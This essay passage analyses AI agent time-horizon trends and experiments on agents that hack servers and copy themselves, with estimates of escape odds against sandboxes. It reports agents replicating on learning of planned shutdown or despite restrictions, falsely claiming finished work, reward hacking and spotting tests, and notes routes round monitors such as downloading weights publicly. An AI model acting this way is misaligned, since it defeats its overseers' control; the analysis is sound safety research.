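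With so few long tasks, reward hacking also has a larger effect. METR judged some successes on the longest tasks illegitimate. If an agent appears to pass 16 of 31 tasks and reviewers reject two of those passes, its success rate drops from 52% to 45%, below the 50% line.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that had no time-horizon estimate. METR has limited staff and says that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, so readers can't infer from a gap in the chart whether progress slowed. For several months in 2026, the best-known measure of agent capability couldn't reliably distinguish the strongest models from one another.

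METR published an update on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The article credits The Information for both figures. They fit reasonably well with the older series, since going from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 to a 40-hour week would take a little over six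 months at that pace.

On the open-ended tasks, by contrast, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish, because no program can score them.

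Automatic scoring can also overstate how well agents do ordinary programming. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real software bugs. In March 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research pieces, reported that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the automatic tests. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

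*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, METR-style time horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Some of the gap could come from that conversion.

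Automatic scoring may be less of a flaw for containment than for office work. A maintainer can reject a clumsy fix that passes its tests, but a clumsy break-in can still succeed, and copying an agent succeeds if the copy runs. Staying unnoticed for weeks afterwards is harder to score and probably depends more on judgment, so a rising time horizon is weaker evidence that agents are getting better at it.

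METR has also begun to use other measures. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied mainly on the ECI, which doesn't run out of hard tasks so quickly because new benchmarks can be added to it. But a point on the index doesn't correspond to hours of work or anything else outside it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

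Three researchers reported in METR's notes on November 16 that recent models are also getting better at telling tests of alignment from tests of capability, often by noticing that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. The experiment does not show whether any model lowered its score as a result.

### Cyber tasks and replication tasks

Fixing software and breaking into it require many of the same skills, but METR's suite also includes many tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Two groups have applied the time-horizon method to cyber tasks alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon on its own cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. This later estimate is for 80% success with a limit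 of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

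| Models released since | Software tasks (METR) | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.5 months | 9.8 months (Lyptus) |
| 2024 | 2.9 months | 5.7 months (Lyptus) |
| Late 2024 | no matching figure | 4.7 months (AISI) |

Time horizons on both cyber and software tasks have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Cyber time horizons have taken longer to double in both periods that can be compared. Lyptus estimated time horizons of about three hours on cyber tasks for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, a quarter of METR's figure for Opus 4.6 on its broader task suite. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different tasks and human experts, and Lyptus capped each attempt at two million tokens. Someone who paid for more tokens might get further with the same model.

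AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capabilities are growing may already be too low. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than either of its doubling rates would predict, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend, as quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A few strong models can also shift the estimates considerably because the period measured is so short. The roughly 15 months from late 2024 to February 2026 allow time for only three doublings at AISI's newer rate and two at its older one.

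AISI also tracks tasks related to self-replication, which test separate skills that an agent would need to copy itself. It reported that the success rate on these tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Software and cyber capabilities have also risen, as expected, since much of the work in self-replication is setting up servers and moving files. The pace can't be compared with those trends, because a success rate is capped at 100% and can't keep doubling. The figures also predate Opus 4.6 and the two models that exceeded AISI's cyber trend.

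Success rates on separate tasks are, by themselves, weak evidence of whether an agent could complete all of them in a row. Suppose replication takes five steps and the agent has the same independent chance of success at each. At 5% per step, it would complete the whole sequence about three times in ten million attempts. That rises to 8% of attempts at 60% per step, 33% at 80%, and 59% at 90%. Real steps aren't independent, and an agent that can retry a failed step will do better than this. But a laboratory that tested only the full sequence could see almost no success for years and then a rapid rise, even though scores on the individual steps had been climbing quite steadily.

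## What extending the capability trend can and cannot show

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as it has since 2023, the best models will reach a working month about 500 days after Opus 4.6, in June 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, the average since 2019, they will reach it after about 745 days, in February 2028.

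Other reasonable choices give other dates:

| Trend | Doubling time | Days after Opus 4.6 | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, first version of the tasks | 165 days | 627 | October 2027 |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 498 | June 2027 |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 338 | January 2027 |

When METR first extended the trend in 2025, it got a date of 2030. The second and third rows cover the same years, but their dates differ by four months, mainly because METR changed its tasks. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so the date in the third row could be anywhere from March to October 2027.

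The starting point is even less certain. If the true time horizon of Opus 4.6 is half the estimate, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon would reach one working month in November 2027 starting from the low end, or in the summer of 2026 starting from the high end.

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then reaches a working month after about 430 days. If each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, it reaches a working month after about 570 days. The gap is modest because a working month is only 3.8 doublings away. For a time horizon of three working years, which is nine doublings away, the same two assumptions give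 2.2 years and 4.9 years.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. An S-shaped curve would eventually level off, but METR has seen no slowing from which to estimate where. Some argue that the doublings must speed up at some point, because an AI that could do any work a person can do would have no upper limit on its time horizon. METR considers this a good argument but warns against using it to predict dates. In one well-known forecasting model, the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding varies between 2028 and 2050 depending on how strongly the doublings speed up.

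Even a forecast for a single year can go out of date within weeks. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Then Opus 4.6 came out. In March, Cotra, by then working at METR, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed the figure would be over 100 hours.

### Reasons to expect faster or slower growth

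Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. This reliance on reinforcement learning is one reason to expect a slowdown. Companies could expand it very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, and they can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power every year.

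The evidence for such a slowdown was ambiguous even while the expansion was under way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that a large expansion might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but it didn't. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR used new tasks to estimate a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

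Growth could slow without much changing the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month. Two more doublings at 89 days each, followed by 1.8 doublings at 196 days each, would take about 530 days, only a month longer than steady growth at 131 days per doubling. Someone who forecast June 2027 by assuming steady growth could therefore be nearly right about that date but badly overestimate progress in the years after it.

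The main argument for faster growth is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, METR also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

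Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the compounding. For progress to compound, better models have to supply more research labor, the extra labor has to produce more research, and that research has to produce better models. The second step could fail, because researchers need computing power to run experiments and AI labor doesn't supply it. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up without such a bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that computing power could still become a limit later. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

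Growth may also differ by type of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar time horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A gap that large is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. It wouldn't affect an agent that can do everything by typing commands, but an agent that has to click through a hosting company's website to rent a server might be years behind the main trend.

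### What critics dispute

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is too flawed to support any conclusions about AI progress. Many of the objections concern the human timings. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts, paid them by the hour (with bonuses for speed), and got around three successful attempts per task. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders. Witkin concludes that the timings, and therefore the time horizons, are inflated.

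Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, which would distort the doubling time as well. A specialist can't do a two-minute task much faster than a generalist, but may finish a 16-hour task in a fraction of the time. If tasks that METR considers 16 times longer than others are really eight times longer, four doublings become three, and a doubling time of 131 days becomes 175.

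METR answers that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even this kind of error wouldn't change the doubling time much. That seems right for the trend since 2019, because a factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings and a fivefold error between the shortest and longest tasks would remove only 2.3 of them. The argument is weaker for the recent trend. The growth from one hour to 12 hours is only 3.6 doublings, so a fivefold error across that range would remove most of it. METR partly concedes this, saying that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, so it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

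Random errors in the timings also distort the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. METR tried to correct for this and got a 50% time horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, about 36% lower than its uncorrected estimate, but it is very unsure of the size of the correction. Estimates for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. If the correction is right, some of the apparent acceleration at the end of the trend comes from these errors.

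Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training, and estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks in METR's largest set carry some risk of this. METR counts 15% of its current suite as having public solutions. When it left those tasks out, most 50% time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few long machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. More likely, the suite has so few tasks hard enough to test the model that each one has a large influence on the estimate. Extending the trend from the lower figure puts the date when the time horizon reaches a working month about three months later.

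One of METR's authors, responding to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive. That was sensible for measuring a six-year trend, but it leaves very little data about the strongest models, which matter most for containment.

### Why 50% is the wrong success rate for containment

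METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. But if 10,000 agents each have an opportunity to escape, containment fails even if only one succeeds.

If each run has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in 1,000:

| Independent runs | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
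|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

An agent this unreliable would be useless as an employee, but across 10,000 runs the chance that none succeeds is about one in 22,000.

Real runs aren't independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

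METR tried one model that allows for this. In it, all of an agent's attempts at a task share one success rate, which can be higher or lower than the average for tasks of that length. If the average is one in 1,000, an agent that attempts the same task 10,000 times has only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. The expected number of successes is still ten, because when the agent succeeds at all, it succeeds about 160 times on average. The 6% is rough because METR chose the amount of variation in success rates for illustration.

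The number of different environments may therefore matter more than the number of runs. Ten thousand runs inside one carefully built sandbox are closer to the 6% case, while the same number spread across companies that each set up their own permissions is closer to the near-certain one, because any one of those companies may have made a mistake that the others didn't.

Laboratories can't easily measure success rates this low. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and runs an agent six times on each, which makes 186 attempts. If an agent failed all of them and the runs were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence). If repeated runs of a task always came out the same way, there would be only 31 independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 9%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent attempts, all of them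 failures.

Even the existing data show a wide gap between what an agent can do occasionally and what it does reliably. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and only four reliably.

### How far the rare successes reach

Since nobody has measured rare successes on very long tasks, estimates of them depend on the curve that one fits to the data. The simplest curve assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each additional hour of a task, with hours measured in human working time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* The reasoning is that a long task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% time horizon *h* is its half-life.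 An agent succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*), so its time horizon at success rate *p* is

*h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For a success rate of one in 1,000, this is about 10 × *h*. For 99%, it is about *h*/69.

METR's logistic curve gives a different formula:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

*β* is how much the log-odds of success fall when the natural logarithm of task length rises by one. If *β* is 1, the one-in-1,000 time horizon is 999 × *h*.

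In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandons the constant failure rate and accepts Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data, which found that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate is constant if the shape parameter *κ* is 1 and declines if *κ* is below 1. The time horizon at success rate *p* becomes *h* × (log₂(1/*p*))^(1/*κ*), where *h* is the time horizon at 50% success. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, gives Hamilton's estimates of *κ* as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Larger models fail less often than smaller ones, but their *κ* is no different.

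These are the results for an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours:

| Curve | One-in-1,000 time horizon | Multiple of 50% time horizon | 99% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 120 hours | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.9 | 154 hours | 13 | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 550 hours | 46 | 37 seconds |
| Logistic, *β* = 1 | 12,000 hours | 999 | 7 minutes |
| Logistic, *β* = 0.59 | 1.3 million hours | 110,000 | 19 seconds |

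The last row uses roughly the slope that METR's published figures imply for Opus 4.6. At that slope, the model would have a one-in-1,000 chance of completing a job that takes a person more than 600 years. That estimate isn't credible, because METR fitted the curve to find the 50% point and has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it beyond that length.

For 30-hour tasks, the curves still predict fairly similar success rates: 18% with a constant failure rate, 29% with the logistic curve at *β* = 1 and 37% with the shallower one. METR would struggle to tell these apart with so few long tasks. For 120-hour tasks, the predictions are 0.1%, 9% and 20%. When METR tested different curves on results it had left out of the fit, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic ones predicted them about equally well.

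The choice of curve also determines how much warning defenders would get. Suppose that escaping from a certain sandbox would take a human expert 400 hours, and that 10,000 agents try independently. These are the expected numbers of escapes:

| 50% time horizon | Constant failure rate | Logistic, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.000001 | 290 |
| 24 hours | 0.1 | 570 |
| 48 hours | 31 | 1,070 |

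Under the logistic curve, the sandbox was never effective, and its owner would find out quickly. Under a constant failure rate, it looks perfect at 12 hours and probably still does at 24, but fails about 31 times at 48. At 131 days per doubling, the increase from 12 to 48 hours takes less than nine months, so a clean record with last year's models would be poor evidence that the sandbox can contain this year's.

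### What the trend leaves out

In that example, every agent had a way to attempt an escape, and every one tried. In ordinary use, the chance of an escape per run is the product of three factors: the chance that the agent has a usable route out, the chance that it then tries, and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose, for illustration, that these are one in ten, one in 10,000 and one in ten. The chance of an escape is then one in a million per run.

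The capability trend mainly concerns the last factor, which can rise at most tenfold before it reaches 100%. Giving every agent a route out would also raise the total tenfold. A change in propensity could multiply the total by up to 10,000, for instance if someone ordered the agents to escape. The factors may also change together, because people give more access to agents that do better work.

Defenders can improve too. With either a constant failure rate or a logistic curve of fixed slope, an agent's success rate depends on the ratio of the task's length to the agent's time horizon. If defenders doubled the length of an escape task every 131 days and the agent's time horizon doubled at the same rate, its success rate would stay the same. Most of METR's tasks have no defender. In passages that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that its tasks seldom punish a single mistake and that their environments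 typically stay the same unless the agent changes them. On a monitored network, one mistake can trigger an alarm and end the attempt, so the trend probably overstates how well agents would do against an alert defender.

Extending the trend may understate what agents could do together. None of METR's tasks involves working with other agents, although agents did cooperate in an incident in July 2026. Cotra points out that people usually split a month-long project into pieces, write down what they have finished and hand pieces over to others. If agents could do this well, a team of agents that can each handle 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

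Agents that can save partial progress would need far fewer attempts to escape. With a constant failure rate and a 12-hour time horizon, an agent working alone would need about 11 billion attempts on average to complete the 400-hour escape once. If the job splits into ten 40-hour pieces, and the agents can recognize and save each piece that works, each piece would take about ten attempts and the whole escape about 100.

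## Experiments on agents that copy themselves

To copy itself, an agent has to get access to a machine, move its model's parameters and its harness there, install the supporting software and start everything up. To last, the copy also has to pay for the machine or stay hidden on it. In early 2025, researchers mostly tested these steps one at a time or gave the agent a machine to start with. By May 2026, an agent had broken into a machine and set up a working copy of itself within a single test, and the copy then broke into another machine.

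### Testing the parts

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, has 65 tasks in 20 families. AISI started from the outcome it feared, an AI spreading across the internet on its own, and worked backward to the four abilities this would require: getting the model's parameters, getting money or computing power, setting up on new machines, and keeping access to those machines while evading human control. One task is to open an account with a cloud provider. Another is to set up copies across a network and see whether a copy can do the same.

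AISI tested seven models. The best of them had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest version of nine families. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because if attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach that threshold.

Models did well at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They did badly at building copies that would keep running and at getting parameters past realistic defences, and none could fool a simple identity check.

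AISI meant the benchmark to support arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. A model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate itself. AISI does not claim that a model which passes every task could put them together.

Even the argument that agents are unable to copy themselves has gaps. Some models failed because they avoided the task, either by reporting that they had finished work they hadn't started or by refusing to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The argument also depends on which route the agent takes. An agent that fails an identity check will struggle to rent servers, but it doesn't need to rent one if it can break into one. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its parameters.

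### Copying onto an available machine

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying process from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave each agent a login for a service that provides containers, which are isolated software environments that behave much like separate computers, and told it to replicate itself on one. The containers all ran on one physical server. The agent had to request a container, transfer its model and harness, and get both running. The researchers deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting within two hours for larger models or 40 minutes for smaller ones.

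Of the 32 models, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of Mistral Large, each succeeded in seven. With so few trials, a model that succeeds seven times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a model with a true rate of 26% has a one-in-20 chance of failing every time.

The small number of trials also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that models gain the ability to copy themselves when their average score on LiveBench, a general benchmark, passes 39. A model that can copy itself 5% of the time will fail all ten trials in about three out of five experiments and look incapable. Counting completed steps can show smaller differences in ability. Llama 3.3 70B completed 32% more steps than Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size released less than five months earlier.

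In OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own replication tests, their models had completed few of the subtasks. The Fudan researchers had more success with weaker models and concluded that the companies had not elicited their models' full capabilities. Before each action, the Fudan harness made the model write down what it understood, what it still lacked and its next three steps.

That may be right, but the tasks also differed. According to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the earlier tests had agents install a different model, such as the small open-weight Mistral-7B, whereas Fudan's agents had to install a copy of their own. But DeepMind's and METR's tests used commercial cloud services, while Fudan used a simplified imitation on its local network that was easier to log in to. It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the harness and how much from the easier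 login.

### Copying without an order

The Fudan researchers told their agents to replicate, but they also describe runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. A few such runs show that this can happen, but not how often.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure how often agents copy themselves when their instructions don't mention copying. They put agents in charge of a service on Kubernetes, software that runs many instances of a program across a group of machines. In one task, a flood of requests overloaded the service and the agent had to restore it. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the service and the agent had to keep it available. They tested 21 models, with ten trials of each task, and concluded that more than half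 showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication.

"Uncontrolled" here means that the agent made more copies than the task needed. These are the numbers of trials in which that happened:

| Model | Overload task | Shutdown task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
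| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The models rank in almost exactly the opposite order on the two tasks. Qwen2.5-72B looks the most likely to replicate on one and the least likely on the other, which suggests that these numbers don't measure a lasting inclination to replicate.

I think the headline result overstates what the agents did. Adding instances is the normal way to fix an overloaded service, and the agents had permission to do it. In the shutdown task, the researchers counted setting up a separate deployment as the correct solution. The copies stayed inside the cluster, and copies of closed models still depended on the developer's computers.

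*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same laboratory, describes a run that suggests a more mundane explanation for some of the excess copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable replacement for its service, which was enough to finish the job, but then saw that the original service was still shrinking and created another replacement. The agent seems to have misjudged whether it was done. Such mistakes can still use a lot of resources. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten trials.

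Zhang and colleagues also report that a threat of shutdown can override a restriction. In the overload task, o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without the restriction, in two when told not to use any of the cluster's resources, and in three when also told that it would be shut down if it failed. The difference of one trial could easily be chance. A more worrying result, which they don't discuss, is that Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials despite the restriction, although the paper's text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly.

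### From break-in to working copy

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and copying together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to take control of a server with a planted security flaw and set up a working copy of a model on it. The agents knew the server's address but not what kind of flaw it had. Over more than 1,000 runs, the researchers recorded how far each agent got through eight steps, four for the break-in and four for the copying.

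The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own parameters. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they copied the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had stored on the agent's machine. The results for these closed models therefore measure how well they can break into a server and install a model there, and a Claude agent that succeeded would install a model weaker than itself. Air and colleagues present these results as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

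The table shows how many runs reached each step. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Controlled the server | Copied the parameters | Started the model | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
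| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. Chance can't explain the rise, because the 95% intervals don't overlap: they are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

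Leaving refusals out of the success rate affects some models more than others. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused only four of 40. I think leaving refusals out is reasonable when the concern is someone who wants to build a worm, because the refusals were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 runs against one server and 327 of 421 runs in the next stage of the experiment. Anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can also train it to stop refusing.

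Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single graphics processor, had the same success rate as GPT-5.4. Air and colleagues write that Qwen already matches GPT-5.4, but the two models had different tasks. GPT-5.4 took control of the server in 94% of its runs, compared with 58% for Qwen, but then had to install a much larger model. The two also used different harnesses, and in the Qwen runs a second agent with a fresh memory took over the copying.

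Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a different kind of security flaw, and started Qwen3.6-27B on one of them with a single instruction. It broke into the second machine and set up a copy, which broke into the third, and so on. The agents made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

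That was one successful chain, and most attempts would probably have stopped sooner. In container tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those chances were independent and the agents could not retry, a chain of three would succeed about once in 930 attempts. Each copy in the four-machine chain had only one server to attack, so the experiment couldn't show whether a population of copies would grow.

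### Why success rose so suddenly

Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 runs and found the model's files in 35, but it copied them in only eight. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37 runs, but its overall success rate rose only to 16% because just six of the 26 models it started answered. Opus 4.6 did better at that step, with 29 of 34 models answering.

The overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step, where each rate counts only the runs that got that far. With the four break-in steps combined into one, the figures for Claude are:

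| Model | Break-in | Finding the files | Copying them | Starting the model | Getting an answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 81% | 23% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |

Overall success increased fivefold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and improvement on the last step alone accounts for a factor of 3.7. Copying had mostly improved a generation earlier, but that could not raise overall success while agents were still failing at the last step.

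As in the earlier five-step example, the overall success rate can jump when every step improves a little. With eight steps, raising each step's success rate from 80% to 97% raises the total from 17% to 78%. Perfecting one step while the other seven stay at 80% raises it only to 21%. For a worm that adapts to each target, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports success rates at three stages of about 80%, 53% and 88%, which multiply to about 37% overall.

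A failed end-to-end test is therefore a poor guide to how the next model will perform. GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 85 runs, but it took control of the server in 77 of them. Four months later, GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs. A laboratory that tracked each step separately would have known that installation was the only remaining obstacle for GPT-5.1.

Air and colleagues say that when an agent failed after the break-in, it was usually because transfers timed out or its context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in at once) filled up, rather than because it lacked capability. I don't find that distinction very useful here, because the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and an agent that can't transfer that much data can't copy the model. Their finding does suggest that some of the improvement came from handling long, slow jobs better,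 which companies want their agents to do anyway.

Because the success rates of the steps multiply, a defence against one step can also greatly reduce the overall rate. If a defence cut Opus 4.6's success at copying the parameters from 100% to 10%, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 8%. But this assumes that the agent has no other way to do that step. In some successful runs, agents downloaded the parameters from a public website instead of copying them from their own machine, although nobody had suggested it. A defence that monitored only large transfers between the two machines would have missed those downloads.

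AI companies now give replication less weight when deciding which safeguards a model needs. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a "checkpoint" that didn't require them, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

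### What made the test easy

Each of Palisade's servers had a single flaw that was easy to exploit. None had the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection that a company might use, and each kept login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also had the address of a server with a suitable graphics processor and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have both this hardware and flaws that current open-weight models can exploit.

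One can treat these missing difficulties as additional steps. If Opus 4.6 also had to find a suitable machine, get past its defences and avoid setting off an alarm during the transfer, with a 30% chance of succeeding at each, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 2%. The 30% figure is illustrative, but the overall success rate could rise as abruptly on defended servers as it did on undefended ones.

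The experiment helps estimate the copying rate in the growth condition but provides almost no information about the other two quantities. If Qwen3.6-27B makes one attempt an hour and succeeds a third of the time, it matches the copying rate in the earlier worked example. Palisade didn't measure what share of real machines is suitable. Nobody tried to remove the copies, since a run counted as a success as soon as the copy answered. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for its own benchmark, requiring a copy to persist and to work in different computing environments.

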